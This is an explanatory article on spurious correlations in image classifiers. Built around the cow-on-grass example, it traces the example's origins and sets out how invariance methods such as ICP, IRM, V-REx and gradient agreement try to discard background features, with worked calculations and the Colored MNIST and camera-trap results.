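# Spurious correlations and the cow-on-grass example: why invariance across environments can discard the features of the cow

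## The cow on grass: where the example comes from and what it calls spurious

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model predict correctly on its training data but causes errors on other data. The standard illustration concerns an image classifier, a program that assigns each photograph one of a fixed set of names. People give the program photographs labelled with the right names, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A feature is any property of a photograph that the program can use to predict the label, such as the outline of an animal or the colour of the ground under it.

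The cow-on-grass example took its form from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a neural network learns to label photographs "cow" or "camel". Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The network does well on these photographs but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Grass is the spurious feature. The cow's shape, face and body are causal features, meaning features of the object that the label names.

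The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It pools all the labelled photographs and picks the model f with the lowest average error,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of photographs, xᵢ is the i-th photograph, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. A low average is a good sign for new photographs from the same mixture, mostly cows on grass and camels on sand. It guarantees nothing in an out-of-distribution test, which uses photographs from conditions that differ from those of training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore divide the data into environments. An environment is the part of the data that comes from one set of conditions, such as one country, camera or hospital. They judge a model by its worst environment: they want the f that makes max Rᵉ(f) small, where Rᵉ(f) is the average error in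 environment e and the maximum runs over every environment the model might meet, including ones absent from the training data. A model that reads the ground can have an excellent average and still miss nearly every cow in the environment "beach".

### From three photographs to a famous experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues offered the cows and camels "as a thought experiment" and did not train a network to tell them apart. For the story, they cite *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), a study of automatic wildlife cameras. The relevant part is its first figure, which shows three photographs of cows, each with the five highest-confidence labels from ClarifAI, a commercial image tagger. For cows in a pasture, the tagger returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass" at 0.99 each, followed by "no person" and "mammal". For the second picture, taken at the seaside, it returned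 "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", but no animal. The third picture, also by the water, got "mammal" at 0.96 but no "cow".

The figure contains no camel, and Beery and colleagues did not train the tagger. They included the pictures to support a remark they described as anecdotal. The pictures are weak evidence for a particular mechanism. They are three different photographs, so the size and pose of the animals may vary along with the ground. The list also stops after five labels, so a reader cannot know whether "cow" came sixth.

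Later papers merged the figure with the thought experiment. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) opens by reporting that Beery's team trained a convolutional network to tell camels from cows and found that it relied on the colour of the background, but that experiment does not exist. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) introduces the classifier as a hypothetical case, then cites Beery for the claim that cows on sand confuse it. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz still credits the cow on the beach to the 2018 paper, although he co-wrote the 2019 thought experiment. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, are more accurate, citing Beery "via" Arjovsky. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) uses vectors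 of random numbers in place of images to represent cow, camel, grass and sand, "in the spirit of" both papers.

The slip does little damage to these papers' arguments, which need only an example, but it makes an illustrative story look like a measurement. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) stays closer to the figure, reporting only that networks misclassify a cow in an unexpected place such as a beach. It also describes the converse error, in which a network may label a lush hillside with no animals on it "herd of grazing sheep".

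### What the wildlife cameras showed

Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than the cows. They used camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The background hardly changes from picture to picture, so each location makes a natural environment. The team chose 20 locations at random in the American Southwest, with 57,868 images and 15 classes of animal, including coyotes and birds. Staying within one region kept the animals roughly the same while the scenery changed. Paid annotators drew a box around each animal in each frame, because giving a whole burst of pictures one species name can mislabel some of them.

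The training images were taken at ten locations on even-numbered days. Images from the same locations on odd-numbered days were used to test the classifier at familiar locations, and images from nine other locations were used to test it at new ones. The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard network of the time, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The error below is top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked class is wrong.

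| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% |
| Animal cropped to its box | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |

In the second row, cropping removes most of the background and roughly halves the error everywhere, so the background was certainly making classification harder. Yet the cropped classifier's error rate is still more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones. The gap shrinks from 22 to 11 percentage points but grows in relative terms. If the network had merely learned to associate a particular hillside with coyotes, removing the hillside should have narrowed the gap more.

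Some differences between locations remain after cropping. Strips of ground are still visible inside the box, some cameras light the night with infrared and others with a white flash, and each camera has its own angle on the trail. The mix of species also differs from one location to the next, but Beery and colleagues found that the overall mix was similar in the two test sets and concluded that it probably does not explain the loss of accuracy. More pictures from the same places would not have helped much. When they trained the cropped classifier on a quarter, half and all of the images available per location, accuracy at new locations went from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%. They estimated that a class would need 10,000 training examples to reach the same error at new locations that it reaches with 500 at familiar ones.

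Detection generalized to new locations better than classification did. A detector only has to draw a box around any animal present, and its error rose by about 30% in relative terms, compared with 115% for the full-image classifier.

Newer models still lose accuracy in new places. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with text, reached 84.77% accuracy on African camera-trap images after further training on them, but 16.17% on American ones. This test is harder than Beery's because the animals change between continents as well as the scenery.

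The cleanest recent evidence on backgrounds alone comes from Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted the objects onto other scenes, some close in meaning to the object and some remote. They then tested 35 models. Given only backgrounds with the object removed, six representative models still picked the right class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Moving an object from the most closely related scenes to the least related ones lowered accuracy by between 9 and 19 percentage points, and all 35 models showed the decline. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human settings than natural ones, accuracy instead rose as the mismatch grew. The curve also depends on how relatedness is measured. Bersch and colleagues took their measure from the internal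 weights of image classifiers, and distances from a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave a different pattern.

The same study gives a reason not to take the cow-on-grass example too literally. Models scored only 12 to 16 points lower on objects against a plain black, white or noisy background than on the original photographs, so they relied mainly on the object. In one network that Bersch and colleagues examined in detail, some errors occurred even though many patches of the image still pointed to the right object, because that evidence was lost before the final answer. A modern classifier that fails on a cow on a beach has probably still detected many of the cow's features.

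### Three meanings of "spurious"

Statisticians agree that a correlation is spurious when it is a coincidence or when some outside variable produces it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) repeats this definition, but machine learning has moved away from it. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and found that 12 of them (4%) relied on causation to explain what was wrong with a correlation. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data. Other complaints were that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it is harmful (80), and that a human would not use it (53). A paper could be counted in more than one category. "Spurious" can therefore mean unstable across conditions, not causal, or unwanted by whoever is building the system, and the judgment about grass depends on which meaning is used.

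Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The correlation between cows and grass is spurious in this sense if the model has to work on beaches, but in dairy country it might hold for decades. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the conditions in which the model has to work, and Bell and Wang complain, with some justice, that researchers rarely list them. The list cannot include every conceivable distribution, because no correlation, even the one between cows and cow-shaped animals, would hold under all of them.

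An intervention tests for causation by changing one thing to see whether another changes. If the pasture is replaced with sand, the animal is still a cow, so grass does not cause the label. But the influence may run the other way. Photographs of cows have grass in them partly because cows eat it and farmers keep them on it. In a footnote to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object that the field has co-opted "spurious" for any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. They argue that the correlation is not spurious if the label causes the feature, and they use the term "environmental" features instead.

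In the model of the data that Rosenfeld and colleagues use, the label comes first and generates the features of both the animal and the background. On this reading, "cow" names a species, and horns and a muzzle are effects of being a cow, so a strict rule against features that do not cause the label would exclude them along with the grass. The rule gives a sensible answer only if "cow" is the word an annotator typed after looking at the picture, since the animal's shape did cause that. Ahuja and colleagues take this second view, on which the label depends on the animal's shape and not on the background. They admit that in rare cases, when the object is blurred, annotators may use the background, which then also influences the label.

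Whether a feature is unwanted depends on the job. Someone building a general animal recognizer does not want it to use grass, however reliable that cue has been, but someone sorting photographs from a single grazing district may very much want it to. Suppose 90% of the cows in the district and 10% of the camels stand on grass, and a photograph shows a brown smudge whose outline leaves cow and camel equally likely. Green ground then moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of cow, so a model that ignored it would be discarding good evidence. In a place where the proportions are reversed, the same inference would be wrong nine times in ten. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* cites findings that people also use context, reacting faster to an object in its expected setting, though the absence of that setting hurts them much less than it hurts networks.

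Bell and Wang give an example of a correlation that is spurious in the statistician's sense but still useful for prediction. The range of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but one could predict tides from moonlight fairly well for as long as there is a moon. Their example at the other extreme, which seems spurious in any sense of the word, is a pneumonia detector that had learned to use the metal token radiology technicians put in the corner of a chest X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position hinted at the hospital and therefore at how common pneumonia was there.

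Work on invariance mostly uses the first meaning, in which a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data through a link that nobody expects to hold elsewhere. People then tend to treat unstable features as unwanted without noticing, because the grass in the cow example is both. But the link between the label and the animal's own features can also change from one dataset to another, and nobody wants to discard those features.

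### Why ordinary training settles for grass

ERM has no obvious reason to use grass. Cows have the same shape on any ground, so a rule based on shape would make no mistakes on the training data, whereas "green means cow" gets the exceptions wrong. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reviews two earlier explanations. In the first, the animal's features are only partly informative, as with the brown smudge, and the background supplies the missing information. In the second, animal and background both predict the label perfectly, and gradient descent (which adjusts the model's numbers step by step to reduce error) leads the model to use whichever is simpler to learn.

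Nagarajan and colleagues then construct tasks that neither explanation covers. In these tasks, a simple linear boundary based on shape predicts the label perfectly, while the background matches the label only most of the time. Classifiers still use the background. In one experiment, the team split images of handwritten digits into two classes, gave each image one of two "background colours", and reversed the link between colour and class for the test. The stronger the link had been in training, the lower the accuracy after the reversal. They trace the failure to two imbalances that the correlation creates in the data. The geometric imbalance affects even a classifier trained indefinitely, and the statistical one affects gradient descent that stops after a finite time.

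If 900 of 1,000 training pictures show a cow on grass or a camel on sand, and the other 100 show the reverse, a model that uses only background colour gets 10% of them wrong. A model with enough capacity can reduce that error to zero by also memorising the 100 exceptions, using an accidental detail of each, such as a fence post, a cloud or a pattern of pixels. Its training error is then as low as that of a model that has learned what a cow looks like.

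*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studied this by running a small mathematical model of cows and camels twice. Each "picture" has one number for the animal, one for the background, and a set of random numbers unique to that picture. The background matches the animal in 90% of the training data and half of the test data, and a scaling factor of 5 makes the background faster to learn than the animal.

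Without the random numbers, ERM first learned the background, which was enough to classify the majority correctly. The remaining error came entirely from the exceptions, which only the animal's number could separate, so training made the classifier rely on the animal instead. The finished classifier did well on every combination of animal and background. With the random numbers, ERM again learned the background first, but then used each exception's unique random numbers to fit the exceptions one at a time. The error reached zero before the animal's number had gained much weight, and with no error left, the model stopped changing.

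Bayat and colleagues prove this for linear models. Given enough data, very weak regularization, enough random numbers per picture and a background that is fast enough to learn, the classifier gets every training picture right but labels new pictures by their background. It labels cows on grass as cows and cows on sand as camels, so it is right half the time when backgrounds are split evenly. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* puts the animal at a similar disadvantage in its numerical version of the example. The animal's numbers are a hundredth the size of the background's, so a rule that uses the animal alone needs very large weights. Adding background measurements also makes it more likely that a rule can fit the whole training set without using the animal.

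Real networks show the same tendency in a milder form. Bayat and colleagues examined Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. They measured memorization by estimating, for each training picture, how much the model's confidence in the right label would drop if that picture had been left out of training. The drop was larger for birds on the "wrong" background. Ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 72.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. This gap is serious but well short of the total failure on exceptions that the theorem describes, and it agrees with Bersch and colleagues' finding that networks rely mostly on the object. Lopez-Paz, who also worked on the Waterbirds study, hypothesizes that machine learning systems in general "quickly learn a simplistic pattern" that covers most examples and memorize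 the rest.

If a model can reach zero training error either by using colour plus memory or by using shape alone, the average error cannot favour one over the other. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a record of which source each picture came from could, but researchers usually destroy that record before training. Their example is MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who assembled MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass, but it also erases how each correlation changed from one group of writers to the next. The method they propose, invariant risk minimization, is designed to use those changes.

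## How a changing correlation is meant to expose grass

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate invariant risk minimization (IRM) with a version of the cow example in which 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, against 90% from the other. They assume that cows have recognizable features wherever they stand. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong, but they want a learner to discard it because it varies between the countries.

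Both percentages give the share of cow pictures that have grass. A classifier needs the reverse, the share of grass pictures that show cows, which also depends on the camels. Arjovsky and colleagues give no figures for camels, so suppose each country supplies 1,000 pictures, half of cows and half of camels, with 80% of the camels on sand in the first country, 90% in the second, and the rest on grass. The first country then has 400 cows and 100 camels on grass, so P(cow | grass) = 400/500 = 0.8. The second has 450 cows and 50 camels on grass, so P(cow | grass) = 0.9. As long as the labels are right, an animal shaped like a cow is a cow in either country, so P(cow | cow shape) = 1 in both.

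| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows among pictures with grass | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Cows among pictures with a cow-shaped animal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Errors of the rule "green means cow, beige means camel" | 20% | 10% | 15% |

How much P(cow | grass) differs between the two countries depends on the share of camels assumed to stand on grass. If 5% of camels stood on grass in both countries, P(cow | grass) would be 0.94 in the first and 0.95 in the second, a gap that is easy to miss. If 20% of camels stood on grass in the first country and 22.5% in the second, P(cow | grass) would be 0.8 in both. The change would then be visible only in the sandy pictures, where cows would make up 20% in the first country and 11% in the second.

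Pooling the countries' pictures hides how the correlation differs between them. The combined pile contains 850 cows and 150 camels on grass, but two countries at 85% each would produce the same pile, as would one at 70% and one at 100%. ERM adds up errors picture by picture, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Keeping the countries separate and training for the worse of the two does not help much either. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a model with the smallest worst-case training error is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. This amounts to pooling the countries in different proportions, and grass predicts cows in every such mixture.

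### The invariance condition

To use the difference between countries, a method has to compare them directly. Let Y be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let Φ(X) stand for whatever the model extracts from a picture X. The invariance condition requires that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] be the same in every environment,

for each value h that occurs in more than one of them. With a 0/1 label, this expectation is just the probability of a cow. If Φ extracts the ground, the condition fails, because green means 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. If Φ extracts the animal's shape, the condition holds.

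Invariance also holds if Φ extracts nothing, because half of the pictures in each country show cows. Invariance alone is not enough, so every method below combines it with some preference for informative features.

The condition also holds if Φ extracts shape and ground together. A cow-shaped animal on sand is still a cow, so once the model knows the shape, the ground changes nothing. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) make the point in general terms in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*: if the full input already has a fixed relation to the label, there is no reason to expect a method that only promotes invariance to beat ERM. The cow example therefore illustrates the condition poorly when shape fully determines the label. The condition matters more when the animal's features leave some doubt. For the ambiguous brown smudge, green ground raises the probability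 of a cow to 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other, so a model that uses both features fails the condition.

### Testing sets of variables

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) turned the condition into a statistical procedure several years before IRM. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) try to find which measured variables directly cause a target. They start from the idea that the target still depends on its complete set of direct causes in the same way when someone interferes with anything except the target itself. In a talk on their own paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with cows, where "tail" and "spots" cause the answer to "cow?" and "grass" only accompanies it.

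The procedure has two steps:

1. Go through every subset of the variables, including the empty one. For each, test whether the target relates to those variables identically in all environments. In the faster of the two tests that Peters and colleagues propose, one regression is fitted to the pooled data and its errors are compared across environments. If their mean or variance differs by more than chance allows, the subset is rejected.
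2. Report only the variables that appear in every subset that survived.

This requirement is stricter than equal expectations, because the whole distribution of the errors has to match. Peters and colleagues give an example from yeast. The activity of one gene varied more in strains with a deleted gene than in normal strains, so the empty subset failed. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, they could no longer detect a difference, so the subset containing that second gene passed.

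If ICP tests each set of variables at the 5% level, then with at least 95% probability, every variable it reports is a cause. This is because the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes, S*, at most 5% of the time. Whenever S* is not rejected, the variables common to all the unrejected sets must belong to S*.

ICP can miss real causes, because it reports only the variables that appear in every subset that passes its test. With a single environment the empty subset always passes, so ICP should report nothing. In the two countries above, cows are half of the pictures in both, so the empty subset passes again and ICP does not report even the cow's shape. If cows made up 60% of the second country's pictures instead, the empty subset and "grass alone" would both fail, "shape" and "shape plus grass" would pass, and ICP would correctly report shape.

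ICP was also cautious in simulations. Peters and colleagues compared it with six alternatives in 100 artificial settings, with 1,000 datasets for each. ICP kept its rate of false reports at or below 5%, while every other method reached 40% or more in some settings. But ICP was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a rival method that exploits non-Gaussian noise. Arjovsky and colleagues also found in their own simulations that ICP rejected most of the candidate causes.

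This tradeoff is sensible for someone who wants to avoid false causal claims, but less attractive for classifying photographs. Photographs also pose more basic obstacles. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and even a small image has thousands of pixels. Nor does any single pixel represent a feature such as a tail. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* that if every observed number mixes the cause with the effect, no subset of them isolates the cause. A method for images therefore has to construct its own features.

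### A regression with one cause and one effect

Before they construct features, Arjovsky and colleagues work through an example with only two:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. X₁ causes the target Y and represents the animal. X₂ is an effect of Y and represents the grass. The task is to predict Y with a weighted sum aX₁ + bX₂, and the weights that minimize the mean squared error are as follows.

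| Variables used | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | a = 1 | a = 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ only | b = 0.952 | b = 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| Both | a = 0.091, b = 0.909 | a = 0.048, b = 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same weight in both environments. It is also by far the least accurate, with more than ten times the error of the regression on both variables, so ERM puts nearly all its weight on X₂. A rule that relies on X₂ fails badly if X₂ later stops depending on Y. For example, if someone fixes X₂ at a million, that rule predicts a value near a million, while the rule Ŷ = X₁ works as before.

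ICP fails on this example because the errors of the correct rule have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects X₁. X₁ does satisfy the invariance condition stated above, which concerns only the expected value of Y.

Lu and colleagues let all three noise variances change (v₁, v₂ and v₃, in the order of the equations). When the regression includes both variables, the best weights are a = v₃/(v₂ + v₃) and b = v₂/(v₂ + v₃), neither of which depends on v₁. Two environments that differed only in the spread of X₁ would therefore have the same weights, and X₂ would look stable. To expose the spurious feature, the environments have to differ in a way that changes its link to the label.

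### From a test to a training objective

IRM builds the condition into training. It looks for a representation Φ, which turns the picture into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w being a minimizer of Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, and w∘Φ means "apply Φ, then w". The sum is the ordinary training objective. The constraint requires that the same w be optimal for every country when Φ is frozen and the classifier is retrained on each country separately. If Φ passes on only the colour of the ground, the best classifier for the first country gives green ground an 80% probability of "cow", and the best for the second gives it 90%, so IRM rules that Φ out.

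In this form the problem is very hard to solve, because checking a single Φ means completing a separate optimization for each environment. One could instead penalize the distance between the environments' best classifiers. Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on the regression example and found that the penalty jumps at exactly the solution they wanted. As Φ shrinks X₂ towards zero, the best classifier simply enlarges it again, so the distance does not fall smoothly. They settled on a derivative instead, which gives the practical version, IRMv1:

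minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

Φ is now the whole model and outputs a score for "cow". The terms work like this:

- Rᵉ(Φ) is the ordinary training error in environment e.
- w is a single number that multiplies the score. It stays at 1 throughout and serves only as a probe. If it were free, training could shrink Φ and enlarge w to make the penalty vanish without changing any prediction.
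- The derivative measures whether turning all the scores up or down a little would reduce the error in environment e. It is zero when neither would help.
- The square prevents environments that pull in opposite directions from cancelling out.
- λ sets how much ordinary accuracy the model should give up for a smaller penalty.

The two countries show why the square matters. A model that uses only the ground and has learned the pooled figure gives green pictures an 85% chance of being cows and beige ones 15%. Its score for green is ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73. With the usual logarithmic loss, the derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ +0.087 in the first country, where the model is too confident, and 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) ≈ −0.087 in the second, where it is not confident enough. ERM adds the two derivatives and gets zero, so it makes no correction. IRMv1 squares them before adding, which gives a penalty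 of about 0.015.

That is a small number, so λ has to be large. By the same arithmetic, a model given only the ground as input would do better to predict close to 50–50 once λ passed roughly 40. The penalty also shrinks with the square of the gap between the countries. With figures of 84% and 86% instead of 80% and 90%, it would be 25 times smaller.

In the regression example, IRMv1's condition can be solved exactly. For the rule aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is zero when

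σ²[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0.

This has to hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, which is possible only if the bracket and b² are both zero. That leaves two rules, Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = 0, and the ordinary error term is smaller for Ŷ = X₁. Two environments were enough for the method to eliminate the effect and keep the cause, as intended.

The rule Ŷ = 0 is left over because of the penalty's form. For a model with one weight β, *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) writes the penalty as the average over environments of (qₑβ² − cₑβ)², where cₑ and qₑ come from the linear and quadratic parts of the loss in environment e. This equals the average of β²(qₑβ − cₑ)², which is zero if β is the best weight in every environment or if β is zero. A model can therefore always satisfy the penalty by ignoring its input, an outcome known as collapse, and only the error term discourages it.

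Arjovsky and colleagues support the method with a theorem. For data with a linear structure, a rule that is invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all the environments they consider. But the number of environments required grows with the number of inputs, and they report that they could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear data, the case that matters for images.

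### Comparing errors instead of classifiers

V-REx, the method that Krueger and colleagues propose, is simpler. It penalizes differences in the error itself:

minimize β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + Σₑ Rₑ,

where R₁ to Rₘ are the average errors in the m training environments and β sets the strength of the penalty. A model that reads the ground makes 20% errors in one country and 10% in the other. A model that reads the animal makes the same share in both, so V-REx prefers it.

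V-REx relies on extrapolation. Consider a model that labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel. If the share of cows on grass and of camels on sand rises from 80% in one training environment to 90% in another, the model's error rate falls from 20% to 10%. In a country where both shares are only 10%, its error rate would be 90%. If a model's error rate doesn't change between the training environments, a larger change of the same kind should do no harm either. V-REx will even make a model worse in its best environment to equalize errors across environments, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge is counter-intuitive.

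For the model that reads only the ground, the variance of the two logarithmic losses is about 0.0075, exactly half the IRMv1 penalty, so both methods penalize its reliance on the ground. They differ in the regression example, where the only weighted sum with equal errors in both environments is Ŷ = X₂, whose mean squared error is always 1. With a strong enough penalty, V-REx would therefore use the effect and ignore the cause. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx does perform poorly on tasks of this kind, where the noise in the target differs between environments.

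ICP requires the distribution of errors to be the same across environments, IRM requires the best classifier to be the same, and V-REx requires the average error to be the same. A feature can pass one of these checks and fail another, so whether it counts as "invariant" depends on the method.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues did not test IRM on cows. They used the MNIST digits, with the shape of the digit in the role of the animal and its colour in the role of the grass. They built the data in three steps:

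1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random, in every environment.
3. Colour each digit red or green to match its final label, except that the colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

The first two disagreement rates correspond to the 80% and 90% in the cow example. Some labels are flipped to make the problem hard, so even a perfect digit classifier matches the label only 75% of the time, while colour matches it 85% of the time in training. In the test, relying on colour gives 10% accuracy. The flips also avoid the problem that arises when shape predicts the label perfectly. Shape now leaves some uncertainty about the label, which colour can partly reduce, by a different amount in each environment.

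| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The V-REx row comes from Krueger and colleagues, who reused the IRM settings and changed only the penalty. ERM relied on colour, as the cow example predicts. Its training accuracy is slightly above the 85% that colour and shape together can deliver, so it must also have fitted accidental details of individual images. IRM's training accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was almost 50 points higher. That was within about six points of a model given no colour information, even though nobody had specified colour as the feature for IRM to ignore.

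I would not read too much into the size of that gain.

Krueger and colleagues mark some scores in their version of this table as tuned on the test set, which would be impossible if the test environment were truly unknown. When they followed a common protocol that chooses settings using only the training environments, ERM, IRM and V-REx scored 52.0%, 51.8% and 52.1% on a benchmark version of Colored MNIST. The penalties can steer a network away from colour, but it may not be possible to find the settings that do so from the training data alone.

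Krueger and colleagues also made the task harder by varying the mix of digits or shades between the training environments, as well as the link between colour and label. They tried 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat it in 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on what they had unbalanced.

### The argument in four premises

Colored MNIST works as a demonstration because Arjovsky and colleagues controlled every correlation in it. They flipped the same share of labels in every environment, so shape always predicted the label equally well, and they varied how well colour predicted it. Nobody sets these correlations in real photographs, and the argument that invariance will remove the grass and keep the cow rests on four premises.

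1. **The cow's features relate to the label identically in every environment.** If this is false, the cow's shape fails the same check as the grass, and a method may weaken it, discard it or collapse. Wrong labels that are more common in one country can cause this, as can cows that are rarer or harder to see there. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that IRM recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough, but his proof takes this premise for granted: it assumes that the rule producing the label never changes, and it treats a feature with a stable link as "invariant and hence causal".

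2. **Grass does not relate to the label identically in every environment.** If it does, grass passes the check and the model has no reason to drop it, however little it has to do with being a cow. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, states that IRM depends on this premise and the previous one together, and its experiments secure the variation by building training sets with spurious correlations of different strengths.

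3. **The training environments differ enough to show it.** Grass may be unreliable in the world at large and still look stable in the two countries that happened to supply the pictures. If so, ICP tends to report nothing and IRM tends to keep the grass. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) calculates for a simple linear model that the penalty on a spurious feature grows with the square of the difference in its link between environments, the same pattern as in the 84% and 86% example above.

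4. **The training method finds the solution.** IRMv1 replaces IRM's constraint with a penalty on one derivative, measured on a finite set of pictures. If training stops at a poor solution, or if a network can make that derivative small while still reading the ground, the model keeps the grass even though the first three premises are true.

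## Treating every image as its own environment

ICP, IRM and V-REx all need a record of which environment each picture came from. In *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) argue that a single undivided dataset can be enough. They use only the country where 80% of the cow pictures show grass, without the second country where 90% do, and treat each picture as its own environment. On this view, grass cannot define "cow" because it is missing from a fifth of the cow pictures, whereas the cow itself should be in all of them.

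They defend the idea by pointing out that each photograph was taken in a different place at a different moment. The usual assumption that all the images come from one distribution hides this variety.

An appendix to the paper ends with a warning that if the dataset contains images labelled "cow" with no cow in them, "we might start to discard the features of cows as well". This follows from the paper's definition of invariance, which it describes as much stricter than IRM's. IRM tolerates exceptions to a pattern as long as they are equally common in every environment. If every image is its own environment, each exception counts against the pattern, whether it is a cow on sand or an annotator's typing error.

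### Averaging as OR, agreement as AND

For each picture, training computes a gradient, with one number per weight. The sign of that number shows whether raising or lowering the weight would reduce the error on that picture. A single picture of a cow in a field gives no reason to prefer the muzzle to the grass or the fence post, so its gradient strengthens the model's reliance on all three. As Parascandolo and colleagues put it, everything looks relevant in a dataset of size one. Any preference for shared patterns must come from how the training method combines the gradients from different pictures.

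ERM averages the gradients from all the images. If one image's gradient changes one weight and a second image's gradient changes another, the average changes both. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR, and say that it can produce a "patchwork" of tricks that each work on part of the data. They illustrate this with two second-hand chess puzzle books. A previous owner of one drew red arrows showing the right moves, and a previous owner of the other wrote out the solutions by hand. A reader can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and notes, but must learn chess to solve the puzzles in a third book.

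The alternative to averaging is a logical AND, which changes a weight only if the pictures push it in the same direction. This slows training, because averaging reduces the total error fastest.

### The consistency score

To define a patchwork precisely, Parascandolo and colleagues score how far a trained model's solution depends on pooling the data. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Start from the trained model and pick one environment, A.
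2. Find all the weight settings that a continuous path connects to the trained model and that leave A's error almost unchanged. Data from A alone could not distinguish these settings from the original.
3. Measure the error in another environment, B, at each of these settings, and note the largest difference from A's error.
4. Repeat for every pair of environments. The largest difference overall is the inconsistency of the solution.

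A training method's score is the average inconsistency of the solutions it reaches from random starting weights, negated so that higher is better.

Their worked example is a network with two hidden units that fits a curve shaped like two steps. Environment A contains the left half of the curve and environment B contains the right half. Changing the last weight from 1 to −0.5 barely affects the fit in A but ruins it in B, so the solution is highly inconsistent even though it fits the pooled data well. A classifier that remembers one cow on sand by its fence post has the same defect, because the weight for the fence post could take almost any value without affecting the other pictures.

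Near a solution with no error, the score depends on how sharply each environment's error rises when a weight moves. Suppose this curvature is 1 in A and 0.05 in B. The ordinary mean is 0.525, but the geometric mean, √(1 × 0.05), is only about 0.22. The geometric mean would be zero if the weight had no effect on B's error. Following the geometric mean of the gradients therefore slows learning wherever the environments differ. But a geometric mean is undefined for numbers of opposite sign, and a single zero would stop a weight from moving, so in practice Parascandolo and colleagues replace it with a count of the gradients' signs.

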